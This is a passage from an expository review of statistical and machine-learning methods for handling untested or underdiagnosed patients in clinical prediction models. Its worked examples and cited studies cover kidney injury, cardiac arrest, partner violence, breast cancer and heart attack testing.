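The largest recent comparison concerns acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models to Identify Emergency Department Patients*, Hinson, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used data from 1,124,017 visits to five emergency departments in the Johns Hopkins system to predict new or worsening injury within 72 hours of leaving the department. Only 34.5% of patients had the follow-up blood test that would show the injury, and 5.7% of those tested had it. Most patients without the test had gone home.

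The researchers trained the same kind of boosted-tree model in four ways and tested the results on visits from 2023 and 2024.

| Training method | AUC, patients with a follow-up test | Mean predicted risk without one, any injury | Mean predicted risk without one, severe injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested patients only | 0.82 | 2.42% | 0.40% |
| Untested counted as healthy | 0.80 | 0.88% | 0.18% |
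| Multiple imputation | 0.82 | 2.40% | 0.39% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.81 | 2.13% | 0.35% |
| Researchers' estimate of the true rate | | 2.05% | 0.58% |

Counting untested patients as healthy clearly did worst, though the difference barely shows in the AUC. It gave untested patients a predicted risk less than half the estimated rate. Multiple imputation gave almost the same predictions as tested-only training, as expected if the imputed labels add no information.

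Hinson and colleagues chose weighting, which they call the simplest method that explicitly accounts for missing outcomes. The table supports this choice only modestly, since weighting came closest for any injury but was further off than tested-only training for severe injury. The estimated true rates are also uncertain. An earlier study at the same hospitals found new or worsening chronic kidney disease in 1.8% of discharged patients and 5.0% of hospitalized ones. The researchers assumed the same ratio, 0.36, between the rates of acute injury in patients without and with a follow-up test.

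The paper's argument for the missing-at-random assumption is that doctors order the repeat test based on medical history, kidney function and severity of illness, all of which the model includes. That seems reasonable for hospitalized patients. But patients who went home have to come back for the test, and the model's listed inputs include no measure of income or insurance, which could affect whether they return. Patients who had the test at a hospital outside the Johns Hopkins system also count as untested.

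Nearly equal accuracy on known outcomes can conceal much larger disagreements between models. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. For 1,650 of them, doctors withdrew life support after judging that recovery was unlikely, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. Like a missing test, this treatment decision hides the outcome. The researchers built ten models that handled those patients differently, six of them with the help of an expert panel. On patients with known outcomes, all ten had an AUC between 0.921 and 0.927.

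The models' predictions diverged on the other 1,650 patients. Doctors often treat a 1% chance of recovery as the cutoff for continuing life support. A model trained only on known outcomes put 30% of these patients at or below that cutoff, and adding weights barely changed this (31%). Copying the outcome of the most similar patient with a known result gave 23%, and assuming that every withdrawal was correct gave 52%. For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%.

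### Correcting a group's rate

The formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 needs no individual data at all. It converts a recorded rate into a true one:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the share of ill people who have the diagnosis in their records, and specificity is the share of healthy people who don't. If 5% of a group has a recorded diagnosis, sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%, the true rate is 0.05/0.5, or 10%. If only 2% of healthy people have the diagnosis recorded by mistake, the true rate is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.5 − 0.02), or 6.25%.

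A developer can use the result to rescale a model's predictions. If doctors detect half of a group's cases and no healthy people have the code, she doubles every predicted risk in that group. In the earlier example, two equally ill groups had predicted risks of 8% and 5%. Dividing these by the groups' detection rates of 80% and 50% gives 10% for both, so the model no longer ranks one group above the other.

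Dividing a model's predictions by a group's overall detection rate can correct the group's average risk, but it leaves the ranking of patients within the group unchanged. Suppose half of a group's patients have typical symptoms and half have unusual ones, and 20% of each half are ill. If doctors detect 80% of the typical cases and 20% of the unusual ones, a model that perfectly predicts recorded diagnoses will give the two halves risks of 16% and 4%. The overall detection rate is 50%, so the developer doubles both figures, to 32% and 8%. The average is now correct at 20%, but patients with unusual symptoms still appear to have a quarter of the others' risk when the risks are equal.

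To fix that, she would need a detection rate for each kind of patient, as in the UK Biobank correction that used people's blood results regardless of which tests their doctors had ordered. The single rate for the group also requires data, usually from a study that tested everyone in a sample.

### Counting hidden cases with two registers

Capture-recapture tries to estimate the detection rate without any such study. Ecologists developed it for counting animals. If two registers list ill people independently, the overlap between them shows how complete each one is:

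total cases = (cases in register 1 × cases in register 2) / cases in both

Suppose a hospital register lists 400 people with a disease, a family doctors' register lists 300, and 180 people are on both. The family doctors' register therefore includes 45% of the hospital's cases. If it also includes 45% of all cases, the total number of cases is 300/0.45, or about 667.

Suppose 1,000 people are ill, and 333 of them have no access to care. The hospital finds 60% of the other 667 and the family doctors find 45%, which gives the 400, 300 and 180 above. The formula therefore estimates only the number of ill people who can see a doctor. People without access to care appear in neither register, so the estimate leaves out those most affected by unequal access.

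Registers can also overlap too little. If one covered mainly private patients and the other mainly public patients, and only 60 people appeared in both, the estimate would be 2,000.

The method gives only a total, so neither error changes any individual label. A developer would mainly use the total as an input to the Rogan-Gladen formula, and the error would carry over. The two registers together list 520 people, which is 78% of the estimated 667 but only 52% of the true 1,000. Dividing by 78% would therefore remove less than half of the shortfall.

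### Bounds and assumed detection rates

If nobody knows the detection rate, an analyst can report the full range of disease rates that the data allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. Suppose doctors test 30% of a group and 10% of those tested are ill. Then 3% of the group is certainly ill. The untested 70% could all be healthy or all be ill, so the true rate is between 3% and 73%.

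The width of that range equals the untested share of the group, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't shrink it. The range is often useless for comparing groups. If doctors test 80% of a second group and 10% of those tested are ill, the group's rate is between 8% and 28%, which lies entirely within the first group's range. If an analyst assumes that untested people are ill no more often than tested ones, the ranges shrink to 3% to 10% for the first group and 8% to 10% for the second. That assumption is plausible when doctors skip the healthiest patients, but much less so when poverty keeps ill people from getting tested.

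Without assumptions, the bounds for an individual untested patient run from 0 to 1, so no program can learn from them. Bounds can still help with evaluation if researchers add some assumptions. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) estimate the worst error a model is likely to make outside the dataset it learned from. They weight the data for the known reasons people are included and assume the worst about the remaining reasons, which they also have to identify.

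They simulated biased selection from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large US health study. Their bound was at least as high as the true error, within a small tolerance, in 97% of cases. Plain weighting did so in 82%, so it more often made a model look safer than it was. The researchers also compared patients in MIMIC-IV with All of Us participants, and weighting again understated the error. However, All of Us takes its long-term outcomes from medical records, so the study's "true" error is probably the error in predicting recorded diagnoses. The method doesn't address disease that was never recorded.

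Quantitative bias analysis is a compromise between reporting a single corrected figure and calculating bounds without assumptions. The analyst chooses a plausible range for the unknown quantity, repeats the calculation across that range and reports all the results.

| Assumed detection rate | True rate if 5% have a recorded diagnosis | Corrected risk for a patient with a predicted risk of 6% |
|---|---|---|
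| 80% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 15% |

If a hospital offers a test to everyone with a risk of at least 10%, this patient should get it unless doctors detect more than 60% of cases. The 60% threshold is more useful than any single corrected figure, because a clinician may have an opinion about whether that detection rate is realistic.

Hinson and colleagues ran an analysis of this kind, assuming that the odds of a follow-up test for a patient with kidney injury were between about 0.4 and 20 times those for an otherwise similar patient without it. The estimated AUCs changed with the assumption, but the relative performance of the four training methods stayed much the same. Another version reweights imputed datasets by how plausible they would be if results were not missing at random. *Evaluation of a weighting approach for performing sensitivity analysis after multiple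 imputation* tested this version in simulations and found its estimates highly unstable.

Analysts can also vary several assumptions together. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* describes how to do this for unmeasured, mismeasured and missing variables. The analyst expresses the complete data as the observed data multiplied by a "bias-adjusting" probability, which depends on the assumed values, and uses this to generate full datasets. A developer could train on these datasets because they contain a label for every person. But the labels would be reliable only if the assumed values were accurate, so it would be sensible to train one model per scenario and look for patients whose predictions change. The ten cardiac arrest models amount to such an exercise, and they disagreed sharply about one patient in five.

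### Facts missing from the record

All the methods that use patients' characteristics depend on the record containing whatever made the clinician order a test, and it rarely does. Schoeffer and colleagues list what their records lacked, including what families told the doctors and some medical information.

Weighting, imputation and doubly robust estimates all use tested patients to represent untested ones, so they all fail when the two groups differ in ways the data don't record. Doubly robust estimates use two models, but the second doesn't help if both learn from the same unrepresentative patients. Capture-recapture lacks information about the barrier that keeps patients out of both registers, and the Rogan-Gladen formula lacks information about whatever makes detection vary within the group. Manski's bounds avoid the problem only by allowing for every possible result among the untested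 patients.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), another study of recovery after cardiac arrest, notes that weighting and imputation don't supply the true outcomes needed for evaluation. A developer who applies a correction therefore can't use the same records to check whether it worked.

### When the record predicts testing too well

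Adding more data, such as every diagnosis code, laboratory value and clinical note, makes it more likely that the record explains why some patients were tested and others were not. But it also makes it harder to find tested and untested patients with similar records. D'Amour and colleagues showed this loss of overlap for studies with many variables.

Suppose doctors test half of all patients, and the record contains ten unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of 60% of tested patients and 40% of untested ones. Knowing one such fact moves the testing probability only from 50% to 60% or 40%. But if all ten are false for a patient, her odds of being tested are 1 to 1.5¹⁰, a probability of 1.7%, and her weight, the inverse of that probability, would be 59. Only about one untested patient in 165 is like this. Hospital records contain thousands of facts, though, and with just 50 like these, a typical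 untested patient, for whom 20 are true and 30 false, would also have a testing probability of 1.7%.

D'Amour and colleagues proved that if every patient's probability of being tested is between 2% and 98%, no program can predict who gets tested with more than 98% accuracy. Higher accuracy is therefore a warning sign that some patients fall outside those limits. Clinical notes make this likely, because a note that mentions a plan to draw blood cultures predicts the test almost perfectly.

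Estimated probabilities can be extreme even when the true ones aren't. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that in a limited sample they can come very close to 0 or 1 and make weighting numerically unstable. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) shows how to check for this. In its example from a US health survey, the estimated probabilities ran from 4.4% to 75.9%, and the two groups' curves almost coincided. But a single curve for each group can't show that every kind of patient is present in both, and poor overlap in one sample doesn't prove that some kind of patient never gets tested.

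An analyst can recover some overlap by leaving out facts that affect testing but not disease, such as the laboratory's opening hours. For facts that affect both, she has to choose between bias and instability. The cardiac arrest data had both problems, since some patients had such clear signs of brain damage that doctors almost never continued life support.

| Method | Input | Main assumption | Output | Use |
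|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | Test results and recorded reasons for testing | The record explains testing, and every kind of patient sometimes gets a test | Weights for tested patients | Training and evaluation, if few weights are large |
| Doubly robust estimate | The same, plus a model of the disease | The same, and one of the two models is right | A population average | Mainly evaluation |
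| Multiple imputation | Test results and recorded characteristics | The record explains testing | Several possible results per untested patient | Training, if the imputation uses information the finished model lacks |
| Rogan-Gladen formula | Recorded rate, with the records' sensitivity and specificity | Both are known for the group | The group's true rate | Rescaling a trained model's risks, and checking its calibration |
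| Capture-recapture | Two overlapping registers | The registers are independent, and anyone ill could be in them | Total number of cases | Neither directly, though it can estimate the detection rate |
| Manski bounds | Share tested and share positive | None | A range for the group's rate | Evaluation |
| Quantitative bias analysis | A range of assumed detection rates | The true rate is within the range | A range of corrected results | Evaluation, or training one model per scenario |

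## Learning methods for partly observed diagnoses

Some machine-learning methods aim to estimate risk for every patient, including those who were never tested. The missing results can't be determined from the data alone, so each method relies on an assumption about who gets tested or diagnosed.

### Training only on tested patients

Tested-only training works if results are missing at random, which here means:

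P(ill | recorded characteristics, tested) = P(ill | recorded characteristics)

A developer can train a model on tested patients alone if doctors' decisions to test depend only on information the model is given. This method also needs overlap, meaning that doctors test some patients of every kind, because a model can only guess about kinds of patients whom doctors never test. In simulations, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* found that this method was good enough when doctors tested a large share of patients. When they tested very few, every method in the comparison left large gaps between groups.

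When the equation fails, the error depends on how testing relates to illness. Chauhan and colleagues list several cases, including one in which testing depends only on whether the patient is ill. Suppose doctors test 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, whatever their records contain. Among tested patients, the odds of illness are eight times the true odds. A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 8 to 9, so the model predicts 47%. Since everyone's odds rise by the same factor, the model still ranks patients correctly. If doctors spot illness more easily in some patients than in others, the ranking becomes less accurate too.

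Chauhan and colleagues still train only on tested patients, but they restrict who gets a prediction. One neural network estimates whether a patient resembles those with known outcomes, and another predicts the disease only for patients who do. In their experiments, this outperformed methods that try to correct the bias. However, they designed it for data in which the excluded patients are a small minority. If doctors order a blood culture for one patient in ten, the model would have to withhold predictions from most of the others. It would also withhold them from more people in undertested groups, which helps those people only if the hospital has another way to assess them.

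### Positive-unlabeled learning

Many databases contain diagnoses but no reliable list of who was tested. Positive-unlabeled learning suits these records because it treats a missing diagnosis as unknown. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains the basic difficulty, which is that an unlabeled person may be healthy or may have an illness that was never recorded.

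The simplest solution, which Elkan and Noto introduced, assumes that every ill person has the same chance *c* of a recorded diagnosis. The earlier formula for recorded diagnoses then becomes, for any recorded characteristics *x*:

P(recorded | *x*) = *c* × P(ill | *x*)

A developer can train an ordinary model that counts everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, then divide its predictions by *c*, a rescaling similar to the Rogan-Gladen formula. The model ranks patients correctly even without the division.

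The remaining task is to find *c*, which equals the recorded rate of the disease divided by the true rate, so knowing the true rate is enough. Without outside information, researchers often assume that some patients are certain to have the disease. If a set of symptoms always meant diabetes, and 70% of patients with those symptoms had a diabetes code, *c* would be 70%. Few diseases have such symptoms, and Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024) write in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* that the assumption is unlikely to hold in health data.

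If the share of true cases that are diagnosed, *c*, is unknown, risk and detection cannot be separated. Suppose *c* is the same for all patients, and the highest chance of a recorded diagnosis that a model predicts is 25%. Since no true risk can exceed 100%, *c* must be at least 25%, but any value from 25% to 100% fits the records equally well. A patient with a prediction of 6% could have a true risk of anything from 6% to 24%. Data from more patients of the same kind would not narrow this range.

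### When some ill people are easier to diagnose

When access to diagnosis is unequal, the chance *c* that an ill person is diagnosed is not constant. The relaxed assumption lets this chance depend on recorded characteristics *x*, so *c* becomes a function *e*(*x*). A developer who knows that function can still train a correct model. Suppose doctors diagnose a quarter of ill people with certain characteristics. Each recorded case then represents four ill people, three of whom the program would otherwise count as healthy. The developer can correct for this by counting each case as four ill people and subtracting three healthy ones.

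If a researcher doesn't know how the chance of diagnosis varies between patients, she can't be sure even of their ranking by risk. Suppose 10% of one group and 5% of another have a recorded diagnosis. The second group may be ill half as often, or equally often but half as likely to be diagnosed when ill. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that, without a clean separation between ill and healthy people, someone with a low risk can still have a positive label. The model therefore has to include how cases come to be diagnosed.

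*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) examines which further assumptions make learning possible when the labeling process is only partly understood. In its experiments, accounting for selection bias improved the models even when the selection process was unknown. The correction that used UK Biobank blood results avoided the problem of unknown selection by measuring the detection rate for different kinds of people.

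Bekker and Davis describe a further assumption that suits many diseases, which is that ill people who resemble healthy ones are less likely to be diagnosed. If one group has a 40% risk of disease and an 80% chance of diagnosis when ill, and another has a 10% risk and a 30% chance, the recorded rates are 32% and 3%. These rates rank the groups correctly but make a fourfold difference in risk look more than tenfold. The assumption fails when unequal access makes a poor patient with obvious symptoms less likely to be diagnosed than a rich patient with mild ones.

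### Comparing groups without knowing the detection rate

Researchers sometimes need only the ratio between two groups' disease rates, which takes less information to estimate than the rates themselves. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) proposed a way to estimate this ratio in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson later applied the method to violence by a current or former partner, where clinicians correctly identify only about a quarter of cases.

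The method makes three assumptions. Every recorded case is real. Within a group, all true cases are equally likely to be recorded. And patients with the same symptoms have the same risk whatever their group. For symptoms *x* and group *g*, these give:

P(recorded | *x*, *g*) = P(case | *x*) × *c* for group *g*

In the hypothetical example below, a fifth of group 1's patients and two-fifths of group 2's have suspicious injuries, and the rest have other complaints.

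| | Recorded rate, suspicious injuries | Recorded rate, other complaints | Recorded rate overall | True rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Group 2 | 5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 9.2% |

The recorded rate of violence is slightly lower in group 2 than in group 1. For patients with the same symptoms, group 2's recorded rate is always half of group 1's, which the method attributes to detection. In both groups, the recorded rate is ten times as high for suspicious injuries as for other complaints, so the method gives suspicious injuries a score of 10 and other complaints a score of 1. The average score is 4.6 in group 2 and 2.8 in group 1, a ratio of 1.64, which matches the ratio of the true rates.

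The method cannot recover those true rates. Risks of 20% and 2% with detection rates of 50% and 25% produce this same table, as do risks of 10% and 1% with detection rates of 100% and 50%. Dividing one group's average by the other's cancels the unknown factor.

Shanmugam and colleagues propose comparing the method's fit with that of a more flexible model and testing whether predicted and recorded rates agree within each group. If group 2's recorded rates were 5% and 1%, no single detection rate per group would fit, and these checks could reveal the mismatch. But they can't detect when a group's risk differs from another group's by the same factor at every level of symptoms.

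If group 2's risk were 1.5 times group 1's for the same symptoms, the true ratio would be about 2.5, but the method would still estimate 1.64. Shanmugam and colleagues consider this situation plausible and prove that the method then understates the disparity. If group 2's risk were half of group 1's for the same symptoms, the true ratio would be 0.82, and the estimate of 1.64 would be on the wrong side of 1.

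Shanmugam and colleagues first simulated diseases from the diagnosis codes of real hospital patients, so they knew the true ratios. Some earlier methods gave more than four times the true ratio, while theirs stayed accurate across different detection rates. They then studied women aged 18 and over, using US emergency department records from 293,297 visits to a Boston hospital and a national sample of 33.1 million visits.

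Partner violence was 2.44 times as common among women on Medicaid as among other women in the national sample, and 2.65 times as common in Boston. The ratio was 1.16 for women in the poorest quarter of areas and 0.87 for women in the richest quarter. The uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent trend with income, although earlier research had found that partner violence falls as income rises. In the national sample, the rate of partner violence among White women was 0.82 times the rate among other women, but the racial differences in Boston were too noisy to interpret.

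The estimates apply only to women who came to an emergency department, and they depend on recorded symptoms. If doctors entered fewer codes for poorer women's injuries, the method would underestimate violence among them. The comparison with women on Medicare, whose rate was 0.37 times that of others, breaks the assumption of equal risk. Medicare patients are mostly older, and the researchers note that the same symptoms indicate different risks at different ages. If an older woman's injury is less likely to come from a partner, the true ratio is below 0.37.

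Newer models of partner violence face the same difficulty with labels. Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence*, combined tabular clinical data with doctors' notes. Their cases were women who had sought help at a hospital's domestic abuse center. HealthDay's *Multimodal AI Model Can Predict Intimate Partner Violence* (2026) reports that the training data included 673 such women and 4,169 controls, and that the model could identify women at risk years before they sought help. But the label reflects both the risk of violence and the chance of seeking help, so the model may give low scores to abused women who resemble those who never come forward. If some of the controls were abused women of this kind, the measured accuracy would not reveal the problem.

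### Expectation-maximization with testing probabilities

Databases that record test orders contain more information, because a negative test is evidence of health. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, by Trenton Chang and Jenna Wiens, uses this information in a method called Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). The method's central assumption is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, group affects whether a doctor orders a test but not whether the patient is ill.

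Expectation-maximization is a general technique for data with hidden values. It alternates between guessing the hidden values and refitting the model to the guesses. Here the hidden values are the untested patients' true conditions, and the method works as follows:

1. Train a disease model *f* on tested patients only. Train a separate model to predict each patient's chance *t* of being tested from the recorded characteristics and group.
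2. In the expectation step, give every patient a provisional label *Q*. Tested patients keep their result, 1 or 0. Untested patients get *f*'s current prediction, such as 0.30.
3. In the maximization step, retrain *f* on everyone by minimizing the sum of loss(*Q*, *f*) + *Q* × loss(*Ỹ*, *f* × *t*), where *Ỹ* is the recorded label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.

The first part of the formula pulls each prediction toward the provisional label. In the second part, *f* × *t* is the predicted chance that the patient is both ill and tested. An untested patient's recorded label is 0, so the formula penalizes a high value of *f* × *t* and lowers her prediction. Suppose an untested patient's provisional label is 0.30. If patients like her have an 80% chance of being tested, the prediction that minimizes her contribution to the formula is about 0.24. If they have a 10% chance,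 it is about 0.29. If they are never tested, it stays at 0.30, so the method learns nothing about them.

This adjustment lowers predictions where tests are common. It is meant to correct the ranking of patients, because the records make frequently tested patients look sicker than equally ill patients who rarely get tests. But under the method's assumptions, not being tested is unrelated to a patient's illness once the other information is known, so the adjustment is better understood as a correction to the ranking than as an estimate of the patient's risk. Chang and Wiens show that the adjustment disappears for untested patients if the formula uses the actual testing decision instead of its probability.

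The predicted probabilities can also be too high, because both parts of the formula penalize a low prediction for a tested patient who is ill. If a fifth of the tested patients with a given set of characteristics are ill, the best-fitting prediction for them is 33% instead of 20%. This doesn't change how patients are ranked, which is what the study measured, but it matters if a hospital orders scans for patients above a fixed risk.

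### How well the method worked

In the main simulation, as in the weighting comparison described earlier, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and the rule that determined who was ill varied. One group was half as likely to be ill as the other but twice as likely to be tested. Chang and Wiens measured the AUC and the ROC gap, which is the area between the two groups' ROC curves. A gap of zero means the model detects the same share of ill people in each group at any given rate of false alarms.

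| Training method | Median AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients only | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| DCEM | 0.787 | 0.768 |
| Untested counted as healthy | 0.657 | |

(Tested-only training scored 0.808 in the earlier comparison.)

Tested-only training was slightly better in the typical case, but DCEM was much more consistent. DCEM had the smallest median ROC gap of all the methods, 0.030, and its largest gap was 0.060, compared with 0.083 for tested-only training. Among models with an AUC between 0.825 and 0.875, the average gap was 0.028 for DCEM and 0.050 for tested-only training, so DCEM's fairer results did not come simply from lower accuracy.

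DCEM's advantage disappeared when the group with less disease was also tested less. This agrees with the theory of disparate censorship, in which labels from this testing pattern leave the ranking of patients mostly intact. The simulated patients also followed the causal model on which DCEM is built, which favored it over methods that make other assumptions.

Chang and Wiens then used intensive care records from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston dataset. They selected 5,301 Black and White patients and predicted who would develop sepsis within eight hours of a three-hour observation period. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so they treated the recorded outcomes as true. They simulated testing decisions, using different weightings of the signs in a bedside sepsis score, and hid the outcomes of patients the simulated doctors did not test.

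In the paper's highlighted setting, DCEM's median AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on the true labels. DCEM therefore recovered most of the benefit of having the true labels, but that benefit was small because even the model trained on them was weak. DCEM's median ROC gap of 0.105 was smaller than those of five of the eight other methods. The task left out patients who developed sepsis later in their stay. Because the testing decisions were simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether DCEM can correct for the way real doctors test.

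### When doctors see more than the record

DCEM and tested-only training both fail if doctors act on signs that the record omits. In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a selection model for a similar problem. It has one equation for whether a person's outcome is observed and another for the outcome itself. Each equation includes a term for unrecorded influences, and the two terms may be correlated.

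Suppose a pale face makes a doctor more likely to order a blood test, and paleness also goes with an abnormal result. The record doesn't mention it. But if a patient's records gave her only a small chance of a test and she had one anyway, something unrecorded probably prompted it. Heckman's correction expresses this as

average result if tested = part explained by the record + *k* × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*)

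where Φ(*z*) is the chance of a test given the record, φ is the height of the bell curve at *z*, and *k* measures how strongly the unrecorded influences on testing and on the result are linked. The fraction is about 0.06 for a patient with a 97.5% chance of a test, 0.80 at 50% and 2.34 at 2.5%. A surprising test therefore gets a large correction, and a routine one hardly any.

The method needs a numerical outcome and a linear model. It also relies heavily on the exact shape of the bell curve, which nobody can check for the untested. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, built a more general version and added medical knowledge to make its estimates steadier. For each patient, their model has three parts:

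- risk score = effect of recorded characteristics + unobservables
- chance of illness = a function that rises with the risk score
- chance of a test = a function of *α* × risk score + other effects of recorded characteristics

The number *α* sets how strongly the chance of being tested depends on risk. The "other effects" include anything that makes a test more or less likely for patients with the same risk, such as a screening policy or discrimination.

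Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the disease's overall rate at a figure from public health research. Since the rate among tested patients is known, this also fixes the rate among the untested. The expertise constraint assumes that some characteristics affect whether a patient is tested only through the patient's risk. Height, for example, may slightly affect cancer risk, but doctors have no other reason to consider it when ordering a mammogram.

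On average, fixing one of a model's unknown quantities provably can't make the estimates of the others less precise. The proof doesn't cover cases where the fixed value is wrong. In 200 simulated datasets, both constraints generally brought the estimates closer to the truth.

### Breast cancer in women under 46

Balachandar and colleagues applied the model to 54,746 women in UK Biobank who were 45 or younger at the start of a ten-year period. During that time 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. National statistics suggested an overall rate of 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the women who had no mammogram.

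The expertise constraint covered height, previous breast biopsy and age at first period. The model allowed race, deprivation, genetic risk and age to affect testing in other ways. Its AUC was 0.63, similar to that of established breast cancer models with comparable inputs.

Later follow-up visits provided some evidence about the untested women. Among those who attended one, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk later reported breast cancer, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. The model also estimated each woman's unrecorded risk, and these estimates were related to family history even though the researchers had withheld it from the model. Of the fifth with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a mother or sister with breast cancer, compared with 7.5% of the lowest fifth.

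Without the prevalence constraint, the model predicted that breast cancer risk rises and then falls with age, although the risk is known to keep rising. The error came from British screening policy. The UK invites women for screening from age 50, so a younger woman usually has a mammogram for a reason such as a lump or a family history. Women who were over 40 at the start of the study turned 50 during it, and many had a mammogram simply because they were invited.

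A hypothetical example shows how this reverses the trend:

| | Tested | Cancers among tested | Cancers among untested | Rate among tested | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 younger women | 100 | 5 | 4 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 older women | 800 | 20 | 2 | 2.5% | 2.2% |

A model trained only on tested women would learn that younger women have twice the risk of older women, and in the UK Biobank data this method did produce a false decline in risk with age. Weighting produced the same error. In the example, the 100 tested younger women would represent all 1,000, but the cancer rate among them would still be 5%. Both methods therefore imply 75 cancers in total. If the expected total from public statistics is about 31, a model with the prevalence constraint has to attribute the excess to something unrecorded about the younger women who were tested.

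Counting untested women as healthy also gave a sensible age trend. This approach was a little less accurate, with an AUC of 0.60, but it separated high-risk from low-risk untested women equally well at the follow-up visits. Only about 1% of untested women have the disease, so few of them are mislabeled.

The model inferred that women with a high genetic risk had fewer mammograms than their risk warranted, perhaps because their doctors didn't have that information, but the size of this effect depended on the value chosen for *α*, which the data could not determine. The results were similar when Balachandar and colleagues assumed that cancer was 50% more or less common among untested women, but they warn that a badly wrong rate could distort the model's results. This risk is greater for diseases that often go undiagnosed, because published rates may count only recorded cases. The data also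 exclude anyone who died of breast cancer during the ten-year period, because it came before the women joined UK Biobank.

### Heart attacks and the luck of the shift

Researchers can avoid the constraints if something unrelated to patients' health changes how many of them get tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found such variation in data on 246,265 emergency department visits at a large US hospital from 2010 to 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9% of visits, either with a stress test or by threading a tube into the arteries. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass surgery, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted as a positive test.

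Researchers trained a model on the tested patients, using 16,405 characteristics known when the patient arrived, and applied it to everyone. Taken at face value, its predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would reveal 2,738 more blockages in the evaluation data, where doctors had found only 266. Doctors clearly knew things that were missing from the record. When the researchers added the electrocardiogram, which doctors see but most datasets lack, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients who had one and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

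Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the model only to find groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged, then checked what happened to those patients. Guidelines recommend considering a test if the chance of death or a serious heart problem within 30 days is at least 2%. Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had such an event. Among the 0.9% with the highest predicted risk, 8.3% did.

Doctors might have recognized the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. If so, they would still have ordered an electrocardiogram (ECG), which is cheap and harmless. The researchers therefore looked at untested patients who never had an ECG. In the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 4.3% of these patients had an event, still twice the guideline's threshold.

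The most direct evidence came from staff schedules. Staff on some shifts test more patients than staff on others, and which shift a patient gets is largely a matter of luck. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, race and income, and differed only slightly in predicted risk. On average, more testing made no detectable difference to patients' health. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, one-year mortality was about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) lower for those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived on the lowest-testing ones.

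That reduction in deaths seems too large to come from testing alone. For a high-risk patient on a Monday evening, the chance of a test was 16.8% on the shifts that tested least and 19.9% on those that tested most. If this difference was typical, nearly every additional test would have had to save a life. Another estimate in the study puts the testing rate for high-risk patients at 32.3% on the quarter of shifts that tested most and 18.1% on average. Even with that larger gap, about one additional test in six would have had to prevent a death. The teams that tested more may also have given better care in other ways, though the researchers point out that lower-risk patients didn't benefit.

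The study also found a lot of unnecessary testing, with about 62% of the tests costing more than $150,000 per year of life gained. A simple model with 49 variables best predicted doctors' decisions, while predicting the test results took 224. Doctors gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained on their diagnoses would therefore learn that heart attacks involve chest pain more often than they do.

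Mullainathan and Obermeyer check a model against outcomes that don't require a test. Death is the most reliable of these because the researchers took it from national records. They counted other heart problems only if the patient returned to the same health system, so those figures may miss people who went elsewhere or couldn't afford to return. The shift comparison also provides no evidence about patients who would go untested even on the shifts that test the most.

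### Whether group affects illness, testing or both

The methods differ most in what they allow a patient's group to affect. Where the table lists an effect on illness, the method allows two people with the same recorded characteristics to have different risks because they belong to different groups.

| Method | Group may affect illness | Group may affect testing or diagnosis | Assumption that replaces the missing results |
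|---|---|---|---|
| Tested-only training | Yes, if group is an input | Yes | Tested and untested people with the same record are ill equally often |
| Positive-unlabeled learning with a constant detection rate | Yes, if group is an input | No | Every ill person is equally likely to be diagnosed |
| Group comparison by Shanmugam and colleagues | No | Yes, by one factor per group | The same symptoms mean the same risk in every group |
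| DCEM | No | Yes | Recorded characteristics other than group determine the risk |
| Domain constraints | Yes | Yes | The overall disease rate is known, and some characteristics affect testing only through risk |
| Comparison of shifts | Yes | Yes | High-testing and low-testing shifts see the same kinds of patients |

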